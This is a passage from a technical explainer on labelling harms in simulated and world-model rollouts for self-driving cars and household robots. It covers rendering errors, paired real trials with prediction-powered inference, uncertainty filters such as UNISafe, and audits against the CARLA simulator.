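3. A diffusion model generates new paths for the surrounding traffic. It outputs positions and headings, not video. The researchers can steer it towards dangerous situations, such as a car cutting in.
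4. The policy practises by reinforcement learning. It sees only the rendered images, while the reward program reads the state and scores collisions, road departures, time to collision, progress and comfort. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The team tested the result on 288 rare scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of real drives. Each test lasted four seconds and counted as a success if the car stayed on the road and hit nothing.

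| Further training | Success | Progress score | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recorded rare scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Simulated driving without the generated traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Failures fell from about 76 scenes to 32. Training on recordings of rare scenes did not improve success, so the benefit came from practice in the simulator. The policy in the third row was almost as safe as the best one but made far less progress along the road, which is why a developer shouldn't judge a policy by harm labels alone.

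The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, whose original policy had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In a separate industrial simulator, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5% over 643 test cases. Over 1,206 cases, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% and collisions at intersections fell by 24.1%. In about 11,000 ordinary cases, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%.

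On roads in Shanghai, the new policy drove about 200 km without a safety driver taking over, while the original policy needed one intervention. This is weak evidence, because a policy that averages one intervention per 200 km would still complete the distance without any 37% of the time. The simulated results are much stronger, but they depend on the same kind of state and collision rule that supplied the reward.

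World Engine's state can also be wrong about real traffic, because a learned model decides where the other cars go. *World Engine* acknowledges that this model is weakest for pedestrians and cyclists. To make the traffic realistic, World Engine also uses a rule that pushes overlapping road users apart. The rule biases the simulated traffic towards safe outcomes, but a developer can switch it off.

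Reconstructed scenes also look worse far from the recorded path. Basant and colleagues found that NuRec's video was about as realistic as OmniDreams's near the path, but its realism fell much more sharply with distance. However, OmniDreams needs far more computing power.

### BirdDreams draws its traffic

*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, also produces traffic that reacts to the car, but it has no stored list of vehicles. Its network is trained to generate two videos together. One shows the view from the car's front camera, and the other is a schematic view from above, with roads as lines and vehicles as coloured blocks. The standard version starts from a single camera image and receives no map or vehicle positions.

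The overhead video is the closest thing BirdDreams has to a state. Its scale is fixed, with 480 pixels covering 69.3 metres, so each pixel is about 14 cm wide. A program could find the coloured blocks and check whether they overlap. This would be easier than estimating distances from a camera view, but the label would still come from a generated picture. A 5 cm overlap, as in the CARLA example, is smaller than one pixel.

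The reactions do seem more realistic. Seo and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of videos in which the car departed from its recorded path. One video came from BirdDreams and the other from a version of OmniDreams that received the same road map but had to predict the traffic from the camera view alone. Participants preferred the traffic in BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and that in OmniDreams in 24%. They reported impossible motion, such as cars vanishing or passing through each other, in 9% of comparisons for BirdDreams and 27% for OmniDreams.

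For labelling purposes, BirdDreams is a neural world model with unusually readable output. It generates two videos that exchange information throughout generation, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. With the same opening image and the same path for the car, one random seed produced a collision and another did not. In a hybrid simulator with a traffic model, a developer could save and examine the positions from the collision run, but BirdDreams outputs only the two videos.

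### When the picture departs from the state

The network in a hybrid simulator may draw a pedestrian in the wrong place or leave the pedestrian out, as can happen with other video generated from a layout. The label L = h(s) can then differ from the depicted outcome D. This is rare in CARLA because an ordinary graphics program draws each object at its position in the state.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* measures how closely a network follows its instructions. Its neutral world model, which depicted far more real collisions than two earlier models, can accept boxes that prescribe where other road users should go. In 158 recorded scenes, the researchers used a program to send a vehicle or pedestrian along a new path, either into conflict with the car or clear of it. They projected the new boxes into the camera view, generated the video and ran an object detector on it.

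They then compared the sideways displacement the boxes prescribed with the displacement in the generated video, measuring both from the road user's recorded position. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.96 for vehicles and 0.84 for pedestrians, where 1 would be perfect. The points lay close to both lines (R² of 0.97 and 0.98), so the shortfall is consistent.

Suppose the state moves a pedestrian 2 metres sideways, from the kerb into the car's path, so that the two bodies overlap by 20 cm. With a slope of 0.84, the pedestrian moves only 1.68 metres in the video, 32 cm short of the prescribed position, and the car passes with 12 cm to spare. The label is "collision", but the video shows a near miss. For a vehicle, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 8 cm. When the recorded position was safe and the new one is dangerous, as here, the error makes the scene look safer in the video than it is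 in the state.

Extra training weight on the regions around road users improved agreement between the boxes and the video, most of all for pedestrians. But the agreement score can leave out the worst error, a road user missing from the video, because the researchers scored only frames with both a prescribed and a detected box. If a pedestrian vanishes and the detector finds nobody else, the frame isn't scored. For example, if the pedestrian is missing from 20 of 100 frames and correctly placed in 76 of the other 80, the score is 95%, although the video matches the state in only 76% of frames. Developers who use the labels should therefore count missing road users separately.

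Basant and colleagues also ran detectors on generated video. The final version of OmniDreams reached 0.40 on a precision score for finding vehicles in 3D, up from 0.22 for an intermediate version. Switching to a faster image decoder lowered the score to 0.38. These figures help compare versions of a renderer, but they are not rates of agreement, because the detector misses vehicles in real video too. The reported scores cover vehicles and lane lines, and the box-control test suggests that pedestrians are harder to place correctly.

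In Bosch's test, Jiang and colleagues used a vision-language model to check directly whether road users persisted without vanishing unnaturally. Their best version scored 0.69, but real recordings scored only 0.67. People don't vanish from real streets, so the checker was probably counting some road users as vanished when they had only passed behind a vehicle. Developers therefore can't use its scores to determine how many pedestrians the renderer lost.

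### A collision with a vanished pedestrian

Suppose the car approaches the zebra crossing at 8 metres per second with no van to block the view. The state contains a pedestrian in the lane, but the network leaves the pedestrian out of the images, so the policy receives images of an empty crossing and keeps going. The car's box overlaps the pedestrian's, and the program records a collision. The dataset then pairs an image of an empty crossing and the action "keep going" with the label "harm".

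The effect on a harm reporter depends on how often this happens and where. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 approaches to a crossing in which the car keeps going. In 1,000 of them the car hits a pedestrian, and in 9,000 the crossing is really empty. If the network leaves out 50 of the 1,000 pedestrians, 9,050 rollouts show an empty crossing, and 50 of those are labelled "harm". The best possible reporter would estimate the risk at an empty crossing as 50/9,050, or about 0.6%, which is a small error.

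But pedestrians may vanish mainly at night, when they are hard to draw. If all 50 cases are night scenes, and only 450 of the truly empty crossings are night scenes, the reporter learns to predict a one-in-ten chance of collision at night crossings that look empty. A car that relied on the reporter might brake when no one is there.

A vanished pedestrian may also leave a trace, such as a faint blur on the road. The reporter could learn to treat the blur as a sign of a collision. It would then score very well on test data from the same simulator, but the blur would be useless as a sign on a real street.

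The same image and label can be entirely correct when something hides the pedestrian. The table shows what a reporter learns from each combination:

| State | Picture | Label | Lesson for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a pedestrian in plain view | The same | Harm | Hitting a visible pedestrian is harmful |
| Car hits a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van | A van, with nobody visible until the last moment | Harm | Vans can hide people |
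| Car hits a pedestrian in plain view | An empty crossing | Harm | Empty crossings are dangerous |
| No pedestrian | Car hits a pedestrian | No harm | Hitting a visible pedestrian is safe |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous, and one version of OmniDreams makes it more likely. Basant and colleagues wanted to add unusual objects, such as rare animals, by editing the first image. The standard model handled these badly because the layout contained no matching box. They therefore trained another version, randomly removing the boxes of moving road users from the layout but leaving the road users in the training video. This version can keep an inserted animal moving plausibly through the scene, but it has also learned to draw moving things that the state doesn't contain. If the car drives into the animal, the overlap rule returns "no harm" because the state has no box for the animal.

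A developer can use the state to catch many of these errors. A program can work out from the stored positions whether anything should block the camera's view of the pedestrian. If nothing does and a detector can't find the pedestrian in the image, the developer can drop the rollout from the training data. This check separates vanished pedestrians from hidden ones, which nobody could do from the video alone. The developer can also look for detected objects that have no box nearby.

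The filter will also discard some correctly drawn rollouts in which a warning would be especially useful, because detectors miss small or poorly lit people even in real video. A person could review the discarded rollouts and restore the correctly drawn ones.

A harm reporter has to give its warning before the impact, so the frames before the impact matter most. Jiang and colleagues say that collisions involving several bodies remain hard for their model to draw. If those earlier frames look right, a badly drawn impact matters little, because the label comes from the boxes.

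### What the state leaves out

The state contains only what its designers listed. The OmniDreams layout has no entry for the depth of a flood or for oil on the road. A developer could add a box for a sofa that falls from a truck, but would also have to specify how it tumbles and breaks. A household robot's simulator that stores only rigid objects would have no entry for spilled soup. If the network draws any of these without a matching entry, *h* can't detect the harm.

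Some gaps are less obvious. In a published example, the layout shows traffic lights in plain grey, which suggests the network chooses their colour. If so, a program couldn't tell from the layout whether the car ran a red light.

Weather causes a similar problem. A text prompt can make OmniDreams draw snow, but the prompt goes to the renderer, not to the physics model. Unless the developer also lowers the friction, the car brakes as if the road were dry, and the label may be "no harm" in a scene where a real car would slide into a pedestrian.

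These omissions matter because unusual scenes are a major reason to use a learned simulator. NVIDIA presents OmniDreams as a way to generate storms, a mattress on a car's roof, and pedestrians who change their movements as the car approaches. A hybrid simulator keeps most of the variety in how things look, but its harm labels still depend on events in the state, which somebody has to write, record or train a model to generate. If the network draws a pedestrian jumping back from the car while the pedestrian's box continues along its path, the label is based on the box.

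This is a good tradeoff for collisions with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The state can represent these harms well, they make up much of what a driving harm reporter needs to predict, and developers can measure how faithfully the network draws them. For floods, spills and falling furniture, a developer still needs a visual judge, despite its errors. A developer can combine the two methods by having the program label collisions from the state and a judge look for other harms in the video. A person can then review the cases in which the judge reports harm and the state contains none, since these may be false alarms or events the designers forgot to list.

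## Correcting labels with real outcomes and uncertainty estimates

A developer who has no stored state to read can still compare some labels with real outcomes. For harms that nobody can safely stage, the developer can look for rollouts in which the world model's predictions are probably unreliable, or measure the model's errors in a simulated world where the true state is recorded.

### Estimating a harm rate from paired trials

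Suppose a developer wants to know how often a household robot knocks over a glass while clearing a table. Rollouts are cheap and real trials are slow, so the developer combines a large number of rollouts with a small number of trials:

1. The world model generates 10,000 rollouts from randomly drawn starting scenes, and a visual judge labels them.
2. The developer draws another 200 scenes at random. In each one the robot clears the table for real, and the world model generates a rollout from the same opening frames.
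3. The judge labels these 200 rollouts without knowing the real outcomes, and the developer counts the errors.
4. The developer adds the average error to the average label.

With Y for the real outcome and L for the label, the estimate is

harm rate ≈ mean of L over the rollouts + mean of (Y − L) over the paired trials

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference and its correction term the rectifier. Suppose the judge labels 2% of the 10,000 rollouts harmful. In the 200 paired trials, the real robot knocks over a glass 10 times. The judge catches 2 of these and raises 2 false alarms. Each of the 8 missed harms counts as +1 and each false alarm as −1, so the rectifier is (8 − 2)/200 = 3%, and the estimated harm rate is 2% + 3% = 5%.

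The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the paired trials:

standard error = √(0.0491/200 + 0.0196/10,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Here 0.0491 is the variance of Y − L and 0.0196 is the variance of L. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8%.

This corrects the rate but doesn't change any individual label. If the paired trials are typical, about 400 of the 10,000 rollouts are labeled "no harm" when the real robot would have knocked over a glass, and the calculation doesn't identify which ones. A developer could use the result to raise a harm reporter's average output from 2% to 5%, but the reporter would still be wrong about which tables are dangerous.

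### When the rollouts add nothing

In this example, the developer could have skipped the rollouts. Ten harms in 200 real trials already give an estimate of 5%, again with an interval of about 2% to 8%. The rollouts narrow the interval only if Y − L has a lower variance than Y, and here the variance is 0.0491 for Y − L and 0.0475 for Y.

For rare harms, this condition reduces to comparing two counts. The variance of Y is roughly the number of real harms divided by the number of trials, and the variance of Y − L is roughly the number of wrong labels (missed harms plus false alarms) divided by the number of trials. The rollouts therefore help when correctly labeled harms outnumber false alarms. In the example there are 2 of each, so the rollouts give no gain.

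If a better labelling system caught 8 of the 10 harms and still raised 2 false alarms, the variance of Y − L would fall to 0.02 and the interval would narrow to about 3% to 7%. Getting an interval that narrow from real trials alone would take about 450 runs.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator and left neural world models to future work. They photographed about 120 objects, turned each photograph into a 3D model, and ran the same policy on the real object and its simulated copy. More than 2,000 other simulated objects were available for the additional rollouts. Each attempt received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. The table shows what happened with 60 paired objects or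 scenes:

| Policy | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of the rectifier | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.25 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, without the hardest position | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The last row is the closest to harm labelling because the policy almost always succeeded. The simulator could not predict the few low scores, and its errors added more noise than its predictions removed. More simulation would not have helped. In a separate check with the general-purpose policy, Badithela and colleagues drew up to 50,000 simulated attempts, but the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000. After that, only more real trials could narrow it.

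Their method is reliable even when a sample contains only a few harms, unlike the bell-curve calculation above. Its intervals contain the true average at least as often as promised at any sample size, provided that the scenes are independent random draws. A collection of dashcam accidents can show how often a world model misses a crash, but a developer cannot use it directly as the paired set because it isn't a random sample of drives.

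They also reduced the noise in each pair by averaging 20 simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions. This should help even more with a neural world model. If a pedestrian steps out in 12% of real approaches and 12% of rollouts, a single rollout will often disagree with a single real drive by chance. Using the average of 20 rollouts as the label would nearly halve the variance of Y − L, from 0.21 to 0.11.

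### Accurate rates and inaccurate labels

Paired data for neural world models now exist. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) matched 540 generated rollouts to real ones, 90 for each of six robot policies. GPT-5 judged success from the generated videos. Across the six policies, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This correlation compares overall rates for each policy, so it is weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

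*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports both. Its world model received the opening images and recorded actions from 105 real attempts by seven policies, and people labelled the generated videos. For each policy, the predicted success rate was off by 4.8 percentage points on average. The published percentages imply the following counts:

| | Labelled success | Labelled failure | Total |
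|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Real failure | 7 | 89 | 96 |

The labels gave an overall success rate of 10 in 105, close to the true rate of 9 in 105, but only 3 of the 10 success labels were correct. Success was the rare outcome here, as harm would be in a safety dataset. With so many false success labels, using the rollouts would have made an estimate of the overall rate less precise than one based on the 105 real attempts alone.

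Rarer outcomes also need more trials. To estimate a harm rate to within half its value with 95% confidence, a developer needs a number of trials roughly equal to 15 divided by the rate. That is about 300 real trials for a rate of 5%, but about 150,000 for one harm in 10,000. Even if the labels removed 90% of the variance, the developer would still need 15,000 trials at the lower rate. A developer who ran only 200 paired trials at that rate would have a 98% chance of seeing no real harm. If the labels for those trials also included no false alarms, the rectifier would be zero and would leave the estimate unchanged.

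Paired trials therefore suit frequent, minor harms such as spills and dropped objects. For collisions with people, a developer can pair rollouts with recorded drives, which cost nothing extra once a fleet is on the road. But those recordings show only the outcomes of the actions the drivers took.

### Withholding labels when the world model is guessing

A developer can also leave out individual labels when the world model has little basis for its forecast. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* shows why with a simulated car that has to avoid a circle and a rectangle. No training recording showed the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers gave the world model actions that steered the car into the rectangle, the imagined car jumped out to a safe position. A classifier that looked at the last imagined frame would have labelled the plan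 safe.

The car's position after the jump is ordinary, so checking whether each imagined latent looks familiar does not reveal the problem. The check has to cover the latent and the action together. In a version of the test where the training data contained no failures, the safety filter accepted 44% of truly unsafe states when its detector used only latents. A detector of the same type that used both latents and actions reduced this to 12%.

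The researchers' own method, UNISafe, reduced it to 5%. It trains five or ten small networks on the same recordings, each starting from different random weights. Every network predicts the next latent as a bell curve with a centre and a width. Where the recordings contain many similar steps, the networks learn to agree. Where they contain none, each network extrapolates in its own way. UNISafe measures the disagreement as

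u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The subtraction separates ignorance from chance. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, because a pedestrian really might go either way, the two terms are equal and u is 0.

For two networks that predict a single number with the same width σ and centres a distance Δ apart, the formula becomes

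u = −log[(1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2]

Suppose the number is a pedestrian's position. If both networks are precise to within half a metre but their predictions are 2 metres apart, u is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. If both are precise only to within 2 metres, the same disagreement gives a u of 0.12.

The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that calibrates a cut-off on data kept out of training. For the car, they held back 500 recordings and found the value of u that 95% of the steps in each recording stayed below. They used the 476th smallest of these 500 values as the threshold. A new recording of the same kind will pass this test at least 95% of the time. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar driving but does not ensure that the test will catch unfamiliar driving.

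UNISafe treats any step above the threshold as a failure and steers the robot away from actions that lead there. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the others:

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

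On a real robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The blocks always started in the same arrangement, so the result does not show how UNISafe would handle other starting arrangements.

A safety filter can treat steps above the uncertainty threshold as unsafe, because it is sensible for a robot to avoid the unknown. Labelling those steps "harm" would add many false alarms to the dataset. A labeller should instead mark the whole rollout "unknown" if any step exceeds the threshold, because the steps after a jump look normal again.

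Withholding these labels can make danger look rarer than it is, since unusual situations are often the dangerous ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenes are heading for a collision, and the threshold removes 60 of them along with 5% of the safe scenes. The remaining dataset contains 40 dangerous scenes among 9,445, or 0.4% instead of the original 1%. A harm reporter trained on this dataset would underestimate the risk in the removed scenes. It would need the same uncertainty test when in use, so that it could report "unknown" instead of "safe".

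### Discounting rewards in HaWMPO

*HaWMPO* keeps doubtful rollouts but gives them less weight when a robot policy trains in a world model. To estimate how doubtful a rollout is, the researchers first had the world model generate eight-frame clips from recorded actions and compared each clip with the real frames. They averaged four scores, three for how well the image features, depth and motion agreed and one for image quality. They then trained a network to take the generated clip, the actions and two earlier images and predict 1 minus this average. After training, the network can assess a generated clip without the real frames.

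The output H is close to 0 for a reliable clip and close to 1 for an unreliable one. It changes the reward R as follows:

R̂ = (1 − α · H) · R

With α = 0.3, the setting in most of the experiments, an apparent success with H = 0.6 earns 0.82 instead of 1.

The score agrees well with human judgment. People marked 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated, and the network separated these from the rest with an AUC of 0.94. Image quality alone had an AUC of 0.31, worse than guessing, so in this small sample the better-looking clips were more often hallucinated.

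The effect on training was smaller. The table shows success rates on three groups of simulated household tasks:

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the world model | 61.5% | 36.3% | 48.2% | 48.7% |
| Trained without the score | 69.2% | 49.6% | 64.0% | 60.9% |
| Trained with the score, α = 0.3 | 77.2% | 52.2% | 61.6% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement came from practising in the world model, with or without the score. The score clearly helped in one group and slightly hurt in another, where a stronger discount of α = 1 raised the success rate to 66.2%. The researchers could find this better setting because they could test policies in the original simulator. On a physical robot, the policies succeeded in 32 of 40 trials with the score and 29 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

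The formula helps explain why the effect is limited. A false success still receives a higher reward after the discount than a rollout labeled a failure, which receives 0. HaWMPO also normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a group of eight contains one false success and seven failures, the division cancels the discount completely, and training reinforces the false success as strongly as if it had received the full reward. If the group also contains three reliable successes with H = 0.1, the false success still receives about 70% as much reinforcement as each of them. For harm labels, a developer would do better to drop the least reliable rollouts than to discount them.

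### Why a world model can be confidently wrong

All of these methods assume that a world model is uncertain when it is wrong. A common measure of uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its prediction over possible outcomes. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* why this can fail. The model can make a sharp prediction when the scene and the action are each familiar, even if the recordings never contain them together. For example, a driving model's recordings may include many pedestrians in the road and many cars at full speed, but no car that kept its speed with a pedestrian in front of it.

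Wen and colleagues instead train the model to report how much evidence supports each step. If S is the amount of evidence and W is a constant, the doubt is

doubt = W / (W + S)

With W = 2, doubt is 1% for a step with S = 198 and 50% for a step with S = 2. Training lowers S wherever recorded steps do not support it. Trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in its steps, so 5% doubt per step reduces it to below half within 20 steps. In one experiment, this measure triggered an alarm before each of an agent's 20 falls, while the spread of the predictions triggered none.

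Disagreement between networks can fall even as a rollout moves further from what would really happen. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) reports evidence that, in the type of latent world model UNISafe uses, long rollouts drift towards latents that the training data supports well. The networks agree there, so the measured uncertainty falls despite the growing error. Gradual drift may therefore never exceed UNISafe's threshold, although a sudden jump might.

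The hardest case is a familiar situation where the recordings lack a possible outcome. Suppose they contain 3,000 turns past a cyclist, all of which ended safely. Every network in the ensemble learned from these turns, so the networks agree that the next one will be safe. The evidence measure also indicates strong support, because the scene and the action have occurred together many times. Yet 3,000 safe turns are compatible with a true collision rate of up to one in 1,000. These methods can detect whether the model has seen similar situations and actions, but not whether the recordings lack a possible outcome. The UNISafe paper acknowledges a related limit, that a forecast can be wrong even when the situation counts as familiar.

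Survivorship bias produces errors of this kind, so an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to remove the bias. Including accident footage in the training data addresses it more directly.

Uncertainty is still a good guide to which recordings to collect next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) used warning signals from inside a world model to choose new data, and adapted a model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 recordings from the new task. A developer who chooses real trials this way should also run some at random. Random trials can expose mistakes the model makes when its uncertainty is low, and the simple average in the rectifier is valid only for trials chosen at random.

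### Auditing the labels in a known world

Confident mistakes are easiest to find where the truth is on record. An explicit-state simulator can play the part of reality in an audit:

1. The developer records camera frames and actions in a simulator such as CARLA and stores the state separately.
2. A neural world model trains on the frames and actions alone.
3. The developer picks new scenes and plans, including some that lead to collisions. The world model generates a rollout for each, and the usual judge or decoder labels it.
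4. The simulator runs the same plans from the same starting states, and the harm rule computes the true outcomes.
5. The developer compares the two sets of labels separately for each kind of harm.

The researchers behind UNISafe ran an audit of this type with their simulated car. They knew exactly how the car moved, so they could calculate for every position and heading whether a collision with a circular obstacle was still avoidable. They then varied how many failures the training data contained by adding randomly steered drives to 1,000 safe ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe ones, for which guessing scores 0.50:

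| Random drives added | Share of training data showing failure | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Uncertainty estimates helped most when failures were scarce and made no difference when failures were plentiful. The comparison slightly favors UNISafe because the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, which a developer with a real car could not do.

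The audit also shows that an average can hide a safety problem. With 50 random drives, the ordinary filter kept the car safe for 98% of roughly 10,000 starting states, and UNISafe for 97%. The researchers then selected 181 states in which the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it. For these, the ordinary filter kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%.

Li and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind when they checked DreamTrue against a simulator's record for 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. DreamTrue's overall success rate was almost exactly right, but its typical error within a combination was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model. A line fitted to the baseline's results gives a predicted success rate of about 9% for a policy that never actually succeeds.

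### What an audit says about the real world

An audit in CARLA can reveal faults in the method itself, such as a judge that misses brief contacts or an uncertainty threshold that fails to detect gradual drift. These faults would persist on real streets, so a method that fails the audit needs repair before anyone relies on it. Comparisons between two judges or two thresholds are also likely to be informative, though a different kind of image could reverse a close result.

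The error rates from the CARLA audit do not carry over to real driving, because real streets look different, real people do not follow CARLA's scripts, and the world model trained on real video is a different network from the one audited. Passing the audit shows only that a method can work under simpler conditions.

The developer can at least make those conditions harder. Simulated training data can contain as many crashes as the developer likes, but real recordings contain very few. This difference mattered a lot in the car experiment, where the ordinary filter looked almost perfect with 500 random drives but was no better than guessing with none. For an audit, the developer should therefore train the world model on about as few crashes as the real recordings contain and keep the rest for the test.

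Retraining on checked outcomes can help some tasks more than others, even within one simulator. When Xu and colleagues retrained Cosmos Policy on checked failures and successes, its AUC for telling the two apart rose from 0.50 to 0.74 in the group of tasks that supplied the examples. It rose from 0.52 to 0.63 and from 0.47 to 0.59 in two other groups, and stayed at about 0.49 in a fourth. A developer who had audited only the first group would have been too optimistic about the other three.

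Their tests on a physical robot arm give some reason to trust the direction of an audit's findings. In simulation, Cosmos Policy had scored most failures as successes. On the real arm, a different world model, adapted to the scene using only successful attempts, made predictions closer to success for 65 of 71 real failures. Retraining on checked failures helped there too. Before it, people saw success in the predictions for 8 of 15 failed attempts, and afterward they saw it in none. But the researchers could not establish that a repair learned with a cup carried over to picking up a cube, so a developer needs some real outcomes for each new task, even after a successful audit.
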